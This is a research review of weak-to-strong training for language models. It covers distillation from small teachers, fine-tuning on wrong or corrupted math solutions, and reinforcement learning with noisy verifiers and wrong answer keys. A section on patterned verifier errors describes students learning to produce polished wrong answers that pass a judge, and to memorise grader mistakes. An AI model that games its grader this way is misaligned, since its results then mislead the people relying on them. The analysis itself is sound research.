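A 1.5B model trained with reinforcement learning was a better teacher than a 32B model trained without it. The 7B student scored 71.2% on MATH after training on all of the small teacher's traces, and 67.2% after training on all of the large teacher's. On AMC it scored 52.5% with the small teacher and 40.0% with the large one, which was no better than its score before training. The small teacher's traces also led to higher scores on the other two mathematics tests in the comparison. Among teachers without reasoning training, going from 1.5B to 32B made no meaningful difference to the student.

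The teachers' accuracy can't easily explain this. The two scored about the same on MATH (59.0% and 60.4%), and the 32B model was well ahead on AMC (42.5% against 27.5%). So something about how the small model writes must help the student, possibly its habit of setting subgoals.

Another possible explanation is that the small teacher was more accurate on the problems for which it wrote traces than its test score implies. Zeng and colleagues' problems came from the same MATH training set, so it had probably practised on many of them. Base models also have bad habits that a student can pick up. On the problem about nested sets, the untrained 7B student wrote a Python program and then made up the program's output. If the 32B base model does this too, reinforcement learning may have helped the small teacher partly by removing such habits.

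*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) makes a similar comparison on summary writing, with teachers larger than the student. Qwen3-0.6B learned separately from two 8B models. The reasoning model's student scored 75.1 on a checklist, and the other model's student scored 56.9, about the same as with no training. However, the reasoning model also wrote much better summaries itself (88.6 against 68.8), so its advantage as a teacher may have had little to do with style. A third teacher's student was slightly worse at summaries but the best at classification, so the best teacher may depend on the skill.

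Larger reasoning teachers helped up to a point. When the 32B student trained on all traces, it scored 70.2% on MATH with the 1.5B teacher and 81.6% with the 7B teacher, while a 32B reasoning teacher added only another 0.4 points. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that weak teachers often suffice, but I think the 32B teacher had little left to add because the 7B teacher had already brought the student within a point of its score after reinforcement learning (82.2%). Moving from the 1.5B to the 7B teacher added 11.4 points, more than the 9.8 points the student had gained from the 1.5B teacher.

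### What the answer key contributed

This experiment relied on gold answers both for the rewards Zeng and colleagues used to train the teachers and for identifying correct traces. Students trained on all traces, or only on wrong ones, avoided the filter for correct traces, but their teachers had still been trained with thousands of gold answers.

The answer key used to reward a 1.5B model for right answers could also be used to reward the 7B student directly, with about the same or slightly better results on MATH. The advantage of the weak teacher is therefore that it saves computation. Yuan and colleagues report that fine-tuning the 7B student was 25 times faster than training it with GRPO when they used only correct traces, and 10 times faster when they used all traces. For the 14B student, fine-tuning was 17 times faster with correct traces and 13 times faster with all traces.

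These figures assume that a teacher already exists. If the teacher also has to be trained, and GRPO time is proportional to model size, training the 1.5B teacher would take about 21% as long as training the 7B student with GRPO. Fine-tuning the student adds 4%, for a total of 25%, so the saving is fourfold instead of 25-fold, before counting the time to write the traces. The saving grows if one teacher is used for many students or if the students are much larger.

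Fine-tuning on a weak teacher's traces could also be a first stage before reinforcement learning that needs little compute, but it may limit the final performance. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short, high-quality solutions and then applied GRPO. The model started with a higher score than one trained with GRPO alone but ended with a lower one, and more fine-tuning lowered the final score further. The short solutions seemed to reduce the model's exploration, and it checked its work less often. Longer traces from a reasoning model might not have this effect.

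Small teachers would be more interesting for problems that have no answer key. A small model could learn to reason where gold answers exist, for instance in school mathematics, and then write traces for new problems where they do not. Training on all the traces would need no further gold answers. Yuan and colleagues did not try this, since their teachers probably wrote traces for problems they had already practised on. Training on all the traces is risky, because the 0.5B teacher's unfiltered traces made the student worse at MATH. An agreement filter like the one Yang, Ma and Liu used might replace the answer key. Another option is to transfer only the change that reinforcement learning made to the small model's token probabilities, so that the student need not copy the small model's weaknesses.

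### Other model families and the choice of teacher

The abstract mentions diverse model architectures, but every teacher and student in the experiments is a Qwen2.5 model, and there seems to be no replication with another family. This matters because Qwen2.5 base models are unusual in already following instructions and checking their own reasoning before any reinforcement learning, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the large amount of synthetic text in their pretraining. A student that starts with these abilities may need only a little teaching.

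Base models of similar size from other companies start much lower on MATH than Qwen2.5-7B, and their gains from the same training vary. After GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B went from 13.6% to 23.0% and Mistral-7B from 4.2% to 15.8%, while Qwen2.5-7B went from 64.6% to 78.2%. DeepSeek-Math-7B gained 20 points and Mistral-Small-24B gained 27, more than any of these three. Those two models, both from Zeng and colleagues' collection, would make a good test pair. DeepSeek-Math-7B scores 39.6% on MATH after reinforcement learning, and Mistral-Small-24B scores 43.6% without it. The teacher would be slightly weaker than its student, as with the 1.5B and 7B Qwen models, but the two models would come from different companies.

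The traces may also transfer less well between model families. Yang, Lai and colleagues compared 11 teachers and found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which come from a distant family, often produced worse students, perhaps because their way of reasoning was unfamiliar. DeepSeek-R1, a strong teacher, was also a poor match for the much weaker Qwen2.5-3B. They found no simple rule based on size or family for pairing teachers with students. On this evidence, a Qwen teacher with a Qwen student is a favourable setting for Yuan and colleagues' method.

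*Tailoring the Curriculum* (2026) measures the match between traces and student directly. Its measure combines the quality and difficulty of the traces with the student's ability, and predicts the student's later performance better than conventional measures do. In this account, higher quality is always better, but the best difficulty depends on the student. The finding on quality fits Yuan and colleagues' results, in which correct traces had the advantage in every pair. Because the best difficulty varies, a filter that favours easy problems may suit some students better than others.

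*Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests individual traces. The researchers give the student the opening part of a correct trace, let it continue on its own, and record how often it reaches the right answer. If the student rarely succeeds even when given much of the solution, the trace is of little use to that student, however good the teacher is. The test needs gold answers and many samples from the student, and the sampling uses up some of the computation that a small teacher saves.

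## What students take from wrong solutions

A student that trains on a wrong solution might ignore the mistake, learn to repeat it, or learn something else, such as how to break a problem into steps and where to write the answer. Yuan and colleagues' students improved even when they trained only on wrong traces, but the experiment could not separate the possible reasons. Other researchers have deliberately damaged training solutions to measure how much each kind of damage hurts the student's performance.

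### Scrambled digits and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, started with 4,618 long mathematics traces that ended in the correct answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these traces and trained fresh copies of the same model on damaged versions. For some versions, they replaced a share of the digits with random ones, which can produce lines like 1 + 1 = 3. For others, they shuffled the reasoning steps, deleted them, or swapped in steps from other problems. One more copy learned from an equal number of undamaged traces that ended in a wrong answer. The scores (in %) were:

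| Training traces | MATH | AIME 2024 | AMC | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 84.8 | 16.7 | 67.5 | 47.6 | 54.2 |
| Correct | 89.2 | 40.0 | 77.5 | 58.5 | 66.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 88.6 | 30.0 | 77.5 | 56.1 | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits random | 85.6 | 30.0 | 77.5 | 54.8 | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 5.4 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 81.8 | 23.3 | 70.0 | 49.1 | 56.1 |
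| All steps deleted | 79.2 | 13.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 | 49.5 |
| All steps from other problems | 77.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 41.1 | 44.5 |

(The paper's table gives the untrained average as 56.7%, but the four scores average 54.2%, the figure that appears in its text.)

Students trained only on wrong answers scored 3.2 points lower on average than those trained on correct traces, losing about a quarter of the gain from correct traces. Most of the loss comes from AIME, where the student solved 9 of the 30 problems instead of 12. On the other three tests the gap averages one point. Scrambling 70% of the digits lowered the score by 4.3 points, and shuffling all the steps lowered it by 10.2, roughly back to where the student started. OlympiadBench has enough problems that the drop from 58.5% to 49.1% is too large to be luck.

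Li and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its individual steps hardly does. When they disturbed only a third of the steps, scores fell by 2.6 to 4.0 points, no more than when they scrambled 70% of the digits. Scrambling every digit, which leaves the structure intact, did more harm than anything else they tried.

The score may collapse between 70% and 100% scrambling because the right digit remains the most common one until every digit is scrambled. Suppose the right digit in some position is 4. After 70% scrambling, a 4 appears there 37% of the time (30% left alone, plus a tenth of the other 70% by chance), and each of the other nine digits appears 7% of the time. A student that learned these frequencies perfectly would still rank 4 first. After full scrambling, every digit appears 10% of the time, so the student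 can't learn from them which one is right. This explanation assumes that the student usually writes its most likely token, or that it never fully learns the noise.

Students did copy damage to the structure of the solutions, so fine-tuning does not filter out every flaw in the data. More than 92% of the answers from students trained on shuffled steps opened with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Students trained on steps from other problems referred to earlier work that did not exist, or announced a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

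Training on correct solutions could also lower a student's score. When Li and colleagues deleted all the reasoning steps from the traces, each still had a correct solution with a step-by-step explanation, but the student trained on them scored lower than before training. Short solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection, lowered the student's MATH score from 84.8% to 70.4%, while long traces with wrong answers raised it to 88.6%.

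The traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that averages 64.2% on the same four tests, ten points more than the untrained student, so this is ordinary distillation. The wrong solutions come from a strong model working on problems chosen for their difficulty, and they may contain pages of sound mathematics before the first error. A weak teacher that misreads a grade-school problem gives the student much less to learn from, so the 3.2-point drop is probably a low estimate for weak-to-strong training.

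### Wrong model solutions against correct human ones

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, compared wrong solutions from a model with correct solutions written by people. Gemma-2-27B-IT wrote 64 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers picked one correct and one wrong solution per problem where they could. They fine-tuned smaller models on the correct solutions, the wrong ones, or the human-written ones that come with MATH and GSM8K. The best scores that each student reached during training (in %) were:

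| | Gemma-2-2B, MATH | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, four examples in the prompt | 17 | 19 | 25 | 39 |
| Human solutions | 17 | 19 | 29 | 39 |
| The 27B model's wrong solutions | 19 | 23 | 40 | 59 |
| The 27B model's correct solutions | 23 | 22 | 38 | 58 |

Training on the wrong solutions beat training on the human ones in all four columns, by as much as 20 points. On GSM8K it also did slightly better than training on the 27B model's correct solutions. But the human solutions are a weak baseline, because in three of the four columns training on them did no better than putting four examples in a prompt. The MATH gains are also small and unstable. Llama-3.1-8B's score, averaged over training instead of taken at its best point, was 15% with the wrong solutions and 17% with the human ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already scored 53%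 on MATH, gained nothing from the 27B model's wrong solutions.

Correctness mattered more on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to hit a target, such as making 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86 with (86 − 50) + 63 − 42. One wrong solution was 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which uses each number once but equals 31. After training on wrong solutions, the three students scored 16% to 21%, better than their 6% to 16% with four examples in the prompt. After training on correct solutions, they scored 34% to 38%. Students can still learn the rules and the format from a wrong Countdown solution, but it doesn't show them a successful search.

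The researchers offer two explanations for the value of wrong solutions. One is that a student learns more easily from a model's solutions because they are closer to what the student would write itself. To test this, they had the 27B model paraphrase the human solutions without changing the mathematics. On MATH, the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-2B's best score from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%. The 9B student scored lower than 37% when trained on the 27B model's own correct solutions. However, paraphrasing made the text only about 3% less surprising to the base model, as measured by perplexity. In the paper's example, the paraphrase also ends with the answer line that the prompt asks for and the human solution lacks, so some of the gain may come from the format.

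The other explanation is that many wrong solutions are mostly right. One problem is to count the ways to choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, if the choice must include English and at least one mathematics course. A wrong solution from the 27B model splits this correctly into three cases: both mathematics courses, algebra only, and geometry only. Each case has 3 possibilities, so the total is 9, but the model counts 6 in the second and third cases and answers 15. One of its "correct" solutions counts the case with both mathematics courses three times, leaves out the other two cases, and gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. A student would learn a better method from the wrong solution. Chandra and colleagues read ten of the 27B model's solutions of each kind and found only minor problems in six of the wrong ones and faulty reasoning in four of the correct ones.

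They then asked the 27B model for solutions that were wrong throughout. In one, 32 gallons of lemonade take 24 lemons, and the problem asks how many lemons 4 gallons need. The answer is 3. The flawed solution multiplies by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and arrives at 9.26. As these replaced a growing share of the correct solutions, Gemma-2-2B's best MATH score fell steadily:

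| Share of thoroughly flawed solutions | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 23% | 18% | 14% | 12% | 8% |

Trained only on flawed solutions, the student did worse than it had without training (12%). At the start of training, the student could predict these solutions about as easily as the correct ones, and much more easily than the human ones. Similarity to the student's own writing is therefore not enough to make a solution useful.

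Results from the student's own wrong solutions, the closest thing here to data from a weak teacher, support the same conclusion. Gemma-2-2B reached 15% after training on its own wrong solutions, two points lower than with four examples in a prompt. It reached 19% after training on either its own correct solutions or the 27B model's wrong ones. The stronger model's mistakes were therefore more useful to the student than its own mistakes, even though the latter were closer to its own writing.

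Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning from Mistakes* what looks like an even better result for wrong traces. They had Qwen3-8B, a small but recent reasoning model, write traces for mathematics problems, then trained several students on either the correct or the wrong ones. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 74.1% on four mathematics tests after training on wrong traces and 72.0% after training on correct ones. On general reasoning tests, training on wrong traces gave scores ten points higher.

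But many of those traces may not have been wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the 3,660 wrong mathematics traces by type of error and put 2,599 of them under "Evaluation System". If the label means the automatic checker failed to match the answer, most of the "wrong" traces could have been right. The researchers repeated the experiment with traces for MMLU, a broad knowledge test, where logical errors were the largest category. This time all four Qwen students scored 2.3 to 5.0 points higher on general reasoning after training on correct traces.

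### One wrong number in a grade-school solution

*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* reports much larger losses. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) used OLMo-2-1B, a small model with public training data, and the short solutions from GSM8K. They sorted the model's own mistakes into six types and wrote a program that inserts one such mistake into a correct solution and carries it through to the final answer.

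In their example, two thirds of a class have brown eyes, and half of those students also have black hair. If 6 students have both, how many are in the class? The correct solution doubles 6 to get 12 students with brown eyes, then multiplies by 3/2 to get 18. To insert a number from nowhere, the program changes the 6 to an 8. The first line becomes 8 × 2 = 16, the program replaces the 12 in the next line with 16, and the solution ends with 16 × 3/2 = 24. Every calculation is right, but the solution is about a different class. The six types change the same solution as follows:

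| Type of error | Altered calculation | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 × 2 = 12, then 12 × 3/2 = 18 | 18 |
| Wrong arithmetic | 6 × 2 = 10.41722, then × 3/2 | 15.626 |
| Number from nowhere | 8 × 2 = 16, then 16 × 3/2 = 24 | 24 |
| Wrong operation | 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 | 72 |
| Right number in the wrong place | 2 × 3/2 = 3 | 3 |
| Extra step | 6 × 2 × 6 = 72, then 72 × 3/2 = 108 | 108 |
| Missing step | 12 × 3 = 36 | 36 |

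The researchers put each error in either the first or the last calculation and corrupted between 10% and 100% of the training solutions. They also varied whether the steps, the final answer or both were wrong. This gave 6 × 2 × 10 × 3 = 360 datasets, plus the uncorrupted one. After fine-tuning on the uncorrupted solutions, the model's pass@2 was 43.61%. It fell steadily as more solutions were corrupted, to an average of 13.80% when all of them were. The model's pass@1 before training was 21.99%, so the fully corrupted data seem to have made it worse.

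Errors in the first calculation did more harm than errors in the last. The most damaging combination was correct steps followed by a wrong answer, and the least damaging was wrong steps followed by the correct answer. This is partly because only the final answer is scored, so a student that has learned to end good reasoning with an unrelated number gets no credit for the reasoning.

A model can also learn to reproduce someone else's mistake. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, a 2026 study of school students' errors, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to continue a student's flawed reasoning without correcting it. The model reached the student's own wrong answer 70.2% of the time, more often than any of the models that were only prompted to do so.

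### Why the costs differ so much

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct lost 3 points from wrong traces and OLMo-2-1B lost 30, possibly because larger students know more mathematics and can disregard mistakes. The evidence that size alone has this effect is weak. Among Gemma students on MATH, using wrong instead of correct solutions lowered scores by 4 points at 2B and 2 points at 9B, and the difference between those losses is only about ten problems. In Tian and colleagues' results with MMLU traces, larger students lost more on general reasoning: 2.3 points at 3B, 2.8 at 7B, 4.2 at 14B and 5.0 at 32B.

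A student's existing ability may matter more than its size. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning a student on long traces helped about as much as letting the untrained student try each problem 2 to 16 times and keeping the best attempt. Llama-3.1-8B solved under 10% of OlympiadBench even with eight attempts, and it gained little from the traces. Their 32B student also did about as well when training updated fewer than 5% as many parameters. These results suggest that the student can already do most of the mathematics and learns a way of working from the traces. If so, mathematical mistakes in a trace should do little harm to a capable student but more to one that still has to learn the mathematics.

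The solutions also differ in length. GSM8K solutions are so short that one early mistake can spoil nearly all of the work. After training on QwQ's traces, Li and colleagues' student averaged 3,972 tokens per MATH problem, up from 684. In a trace that long, a mistake near the end leaves a great deal of sound work before it. This explanation fits the findings that errors in the first calculation do more harm and that solutions wrong throughout gave poor results. But no one seems to have varied the length of the traces while holding the share of wrong steps constant.

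The best-tested explanation is whether the errors are random or systematic. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) trained small models from scratch on problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86M parameters gave it 59.0%, measured against every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. When one false rule generated all the errors for a type of problem, the figure was 48.8%, so the model did not favor the correct solution. On new problems, the models answered correctly 52.8% of the time after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the false rule.

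The contrast held in models of up to 3.08B parameters, although the effect of random errors was modest (56.6% against 49.3%). The model preferred the false solution more often when the false rule was more common, in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the rule and in 90% when 80% did. These models were trained from scratch, whereas a pretrained student has already seen other evidence about arithmetic, so the exact percentages should not carry over.

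Random digits are an extreme case of unpredictable error, which helps to explain why Li and colleagues' student tolerated so many of them. If 70% of the digits had instead been one too high, the wrong digit would have been the most common one, and I expect the student would have learned it. The six error types in GSM8K give weaker support to the idea that unpredictable errors do less harm. Numbers from nowhere, which the program draws at random from 1 to 1,000, did less harm than the other types. But arithmetic errors also vary at random in size, and they did not do less harm.

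A weak teacher's mistakes are often systematic. The teacher that overlooked "twice" in the problem about John's roommates may well overlook it in similar problems, and a student could learn this as a rule. Burns and colleagues' students similarly picked up their teachers' classification mistakes. Random corruption therefore probably makes students look more robust than they would be with a real weak teacher.

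### Right answers after invalid reasoning

Most of these experiments score only final answers, so they can miss bad reasoning. In formal tasks, a program can verify every step, which is a stricter check than the one Bansal and colleagues made with Gemini.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained 0.5B models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training examples contained a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, followed by the correct path. The trace lists each cell that the search considers, the length of the path to it from the start, and an estimate of the distance left. In a corrupted version of the data, the researchers gave each maze a trace from a different maze. Models trained on these irrelevant traces found paths about as well as models trained on the right ones, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Both did much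 better than models trained on the paths alone.

This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose student did badly when its traces contained steps from other problems. Two differences could explain the conflict. A swapped maze trace is still one complete search in the right order, while Li and colleagues mixed steps from many problems into a single trace. The maze models also could not solve mazes before training, so they had no existing skill to lose, whereas the 32B student could already solve most MATH problems. Both experiments kept the final solution correct, so neither shows what happens when a weak teacher's final solution is also wrong.

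The result extends beyond mazes to question answering. *Position* (2025), which argues against reading such traces as thought, describes an experiment in which a model trained on correct final answers with incorrect steps did better than one trained with correct steps.

Invalid reasoning can also appear when the training traces are sound. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on artificial grade-school problems gave almost entirely valid reasoning for problems with 15 operations. At 23 operations, 31.6% of their correct answers came with an invalid trace, so a correct answer is weaker evidence of valid reasoning on harder problems.

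In the same experiment, the student clearly copied a useless habit. When every training trace contained unnecessary calculations, the student added an average of 2.5 of them to problems with 15 operations, and only 40% of its traces had none, compared with 99.9% after training on ordinary traces. The habit would not have shown up in its answers.

### What reinforcement learning repairs

Fine-tuning is often only the first stage of training, and the damage it does may not last. Misra and colleagues ran GRPO on GSM8K after each of their 361 fine-tuning runs, and pass@2 rose to about 60% regardless of how many solutions had been corrupted. The run without corruption reached 60.71%, and the worst of the 360 runs with corruption ended only 1.83 points lower. Scores after fine-tuning had almost no correlation with scores after GRPO.

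The GRPO stage used the original GSM8K problems and their correct answers. Suppose a student trained on corrupted solutions samples eight answers to the problem about brown eyes, and only one is 18, the correct answer. That answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. Training then makes 18 more likely and wrong answers like 24 and 72 less likely, whatever the fine-tuning data contained. Over 40,000 steps, even a student that is rarely right will produce some correct answers to reinforce. The student therefore relied on the reward to remove its errors, and the reward used correct answers that a weak teacher would not have.

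Some fine-tuning was still necessary, since GRPO alone reached only 35.00%. To test what the fine-tuning contributed, the researchers replaced the GSM8K solutions with three-line examples that conveyed only a layout: a question such as "What is 655 + 115?", a line of "reasoning" that gives the sum as 26, and 26 as the final answer. After training on eight of these examples and then GRPO, the model scored 69.30%, almost nine points more than after training on thousands of correct solutions.

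Examples with wrong sums are unlikely to be better for training than examples with correct ones. Eight examples with correct sums led to 60.93%, but larger sets of them reached up to 69.82%. The eight-point gap between the two smallest sets probably reflects variation between runs more than the value of errors. The examples all had the same layout, which mattered because the grader accepted an answer only if it came after a fixed marker, and GRPO without any fine-tuning had produced poorly formatted traces. That model solved 80.1% of problems when given 32 attempts at each, so it was able to solve many that it missed in a single attempt. Eight examples may have been enough to show it where to put the answer.

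The reason eight examples would beat a full set of correct solutions is less obvious. Misra and colleagues suggest that long training on one style of solution narrows what the model tries during GRPO, which would fit Zeng and colleagues' results with Mistral-Small-24B. Training on a weak teacher's solutions could have the same effect even if all of them were correct.

This evidence comes from one 1B model on one easy dataset, and it concerns answers rather than reasoning. Rewarding the final answer removes only the errors that change it. In the maze experiments, GRPO also raised the share of correct paths, but the traces did not become more valid and in some cases became less valid.

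Wrong reasoning can also serve as practice material. *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (Amjith, Dusad and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to continue from flawed first steps that GPT-4o-mini wrote for competition problems. One such step gives each angle of a regular polygon with *n* sides as 180*n* ÷ (*n* − 2) degrees instead of 180(*n* − 2) ÷ *n*, which makes the angles of a heptagon an impossible 252 degrees. The model earned a reward only if it still reached the correct answer, so it had to recover from the mistake instead of imitating it.

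The scores (in %) on 100 problems were:

| | Ordinary problems | Problems with a flawed first step |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31 | 20 |
| GRPO without flawed steps | 41 | 19 |
| GRPO with arithmetic errors | 37 | 21 |
| GRPO with reasoning errors | 38 | 23 |
| GRPO with both kinds, mixed with clean problems | 41 | 24 |

The mixed training did as well as ordinary GRPO on ordinary problems and solved five more of the problems with a flawed start. Each score has a standard error of four or five points, so the advantage could easily be due to chance. If it holds up, a weak teacher's mistakes could be useful starting points for a student to recover from, provided there is a way to check whether the student has recovered.

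That again requires a reliable source of correct answers. If the reward comes from another model that makes the same mistakes as the weak teacher, GRPO will reinforce the errors it removed here.

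## Reinforcement learning with a verifier that makes mistakes

A weak teacher can train a student by judging its answers, even if the teacher can't write solutions good enough to copy. Accepting right answers more often than wrong ones is nearly enough, provided the teacher's mistakes are random. If they follow a pattern, the student can learn the pattern.

### How much signal random errors leave

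Suppose a verifier accepts right answers with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *f*. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the average reward is *t* for a right answer and *f* for a wrong one, a gap of *t* − *f*. The gap is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts answers at random. If it is negative, training makes the student worse.

Suppose a verifier accepts a right answer with probability *t* = 0.9 and a wrong one with probability *f* = 0.3, and a student gives eight answers to a problem, two of them right. On average, the verifier accepts 1.8 right answers and 1.8 wrong ones. The reward still favors right answers, because they make up half of the accepted answers but only a quarter of all eight.

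When GRPO normalises rewards with a group mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of about 0.50, a right answer gets an average advantage of roughly +0.90 and a wrong one −0.30. With a perfect verifier, these would be +1.73 and −0.58. The verifier's errors shrink the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers to 60% of its full size, and the gap in advantage to 52%.

Dividing by the standard deviation cannot reverse the signal, but it makes errors more harmful on hard problems. If only one of the eight answers is right, this verifier leaves 41% of the gap in advantage between right and wrong answers that a perfect verifier would give. If all eight are wrong, a perfect verifier does no harm because it rejects them all, but the noisy verifier accepts at least one 94% of the time. A lone accepted answer then gets the same advantage as a lone right one. When the errors are independent,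 these updates favour different wrong answers at different times and tend to cancel out.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the gap in advantage as (*t* − *f*) ÷ σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. They argue that random errors affect how fast the student learns but not where it ends up, since wrong answers die out as long as *t* is greater than *f*. By their estimate, a gap of 0.5 between *t* and *f* roughly doubles the number of training steps. Their formulas predict a greater slowdown late in training if the verifier sometimes rejects right answers. Cutting the remaining errors a hundredfold then takes 100 times as many steps, compared with 10 times for a perfect verifier. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with artificial errors in the rewards, its validation score rose if *t* was above *f* and fell if it was below.

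Accuracy is a poor measure of a verifier's value for training. If a student gets 10% of its answers right, a verifier that rejects everything is 90% accurate but provides no training signal.

### Errors that form a pattern

The calculation assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Suppose that 30% of the student's wrong answers are polished and always pass, while the rest are clumsy and never do. Overall, *t* is still 0.9 and *f* is still 0.3, but a polished wrong answer now earns 1, while a right answer earns only 0.9 on average. At first, both become more common as they replace clumsy answers, so accuracy rises. Once the clumsy answers are gone, polished wrong answers start to replace right ones, and accuracy falls.

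Independent flips in the verdict, such as those caused by random crashes in a test program, change from one attempt to the next, so they don't consistently reward any particular wrong answer. A wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer whenever its problem comes up. A model judge can misjudge a whole class of answers across many problems, and a student can learn to produce more of that class or to avoid it.

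*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested which grader errors carry over to new questions. Two student models, with 7B and 8B parameters, were trained to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the students' wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of those to new questions, as expected by chance. The students had memorised individual grader errors without learning anything general from them.

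A judge's systematic errors did spread to the student it trained. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, including Rome for the Roman Republic. The Llama student then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could previously name, although none of them had appeared in training. In a separate test with a more lenient grader, changing only those 12 verdicts from acceptance to rejection raised refusals from 5% to 90%. A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges made the same error.

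Good judgement carried over much less to new questions. A grader that knew the facts added about one corrected answer per hundred new questions, compared with rewarding students for matching the majority of their own earlier answers. A knowledgeable grader could help more with reasoning, because a method that solves one mathematics problem may solve the next, while knowing one capital does not help with another.

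### Up to 30% random errors in programming rewards

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) added errors to the rewards for short Python problems from MBPP. It used 374 problems for training and 90 for validation. Each problem had three tests, and the reward was the share of tests a program passed. The main students were Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, with smaller checks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B.

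They reversed test results in four ways: one result at a time, all the results for one answer, one test's results for every answer in a group, or all the results for a whole group. They drew the errors afresh on each pass through the data. In the main series, which reversed whole groups, Qwen3 8B's best validation scores were:

| Share of groups reversed | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.7% |
| 0% | 90.0% |
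| 5% | 88.8% |
| 10% | 89.4% |
| 15% | 89.2% |
| 20% | 89.6% |
| 25% | 88.4% |
| 30% | 88.0% |
| 40% | 81.7% |
| 50% | 59.9% |

The paper's main claim is that error rates of up to 15% reduce performance by less than two points. At 15%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 1.0. At 50%, the verdicts carry no information about correctness, but the student still improved by 11 points. The errors did not affect the penalty for answers without any code, so the student could still learn the format.

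Reversing the verdicts on a whole group is a mild kind of error, though. If all the answers in a group are equally good, they still get equal rewards after the reversal, and GRPO makes no update. Reversing the verdict on only one of them creates a false difference. At an error rate of 10%, reversing the verdicts on single answers, or single test results, lowered the two main students' scores by three to five points, compared with at most 1.5 for errors that affected the whole group. These results suggest that the type of error matters, although Plesner and colleagues conclude that it does not. A weak judge misjudges individual answers, so the larger losses better indicate how much it would lower scores.

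On GPQA's science questions, Qwen3 8B rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with correct rewards and to 60.3% with rewards reversed in 30% of the groups. This is a weak test of robustness because correct rewards added only six points and the evaluation used only 198 questions.

### A 4B judge for an 8B student

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the program that runs the tests with a language model, which read the student's code and predicted whether it would pass each test. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the student, Qwen3 8B, reached 87.1%, close to the 90.1% it reached with real tests. With Qwen3-4B, a model half the student's size, as the judge, the student peaked at 70.4% early in training and ended at 65.2%.

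The student improved by 22 points at its peak when trained on a smaller model's verdicts. Some of this gain probably came from learning the format, since uninformative verdicts had given 11 points. There was also only one training run per judge. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct code, but the 4B judge also accepted a lot of faulty code, so its precision was about 15 points lower than the larger judge's.

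The researchers first used this comparison to advise making verifiers precise even if they reject more correct answers. Their revised paper no longer supports this as a general rule. The two judges differed in overall accuracy as well as precision, and a new experiment with 25 combinations of false-acceptance and false-rejection rates could not separate the effects of the two errors. Each error accepted or rejected a whole group of answers, so all of them got the same reward and the student learned nothing about correctness from that group.

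The formula from Rad and colleagues suggests that whether a lenient or a strict verifier is better depends on the problem's difficulty. Suppose the lenient verifier accepts every right answer and 30% of wrong ones, while the strict one accepts 70% of right answers and no wrong ones. Both have a reward gap of 0.7 between right and wrong answers. On a problem that the student gets right one time in eight, the gap in advantage is 1.44 with the lenient verifier and 2.48 with the strict one. On a problem it gets right seven times in eight, the two figures swap. Precision is therefore most valuable on hard problems, where a weak judge is also likely to be least reliable.

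### Wrong answer keys

A weak teacher could also write the answer key. The errors in the key would then stay the same throughout training, and the harm would depend on whether the student ever gives the same wrong answers.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label *active* if the student sometimes gives that answer and *inactive* if it never does. In the problem about John's roommates, the right answer is 25. A label of 1,000 would be inactive, so every attempt would score zero and the student would learn nothing from the problem. A label of 15 would be active, because the student would be rewarded each time it overlooked the word "twice". Yang, Ma and Liu's agreement filter worked because shared mistakes were rare. For the same reason, many of a weak teacher's wrong labels would be inactive, although a student that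 makes eight attempts at a problem has eight chances to give the wrong answer on the label.

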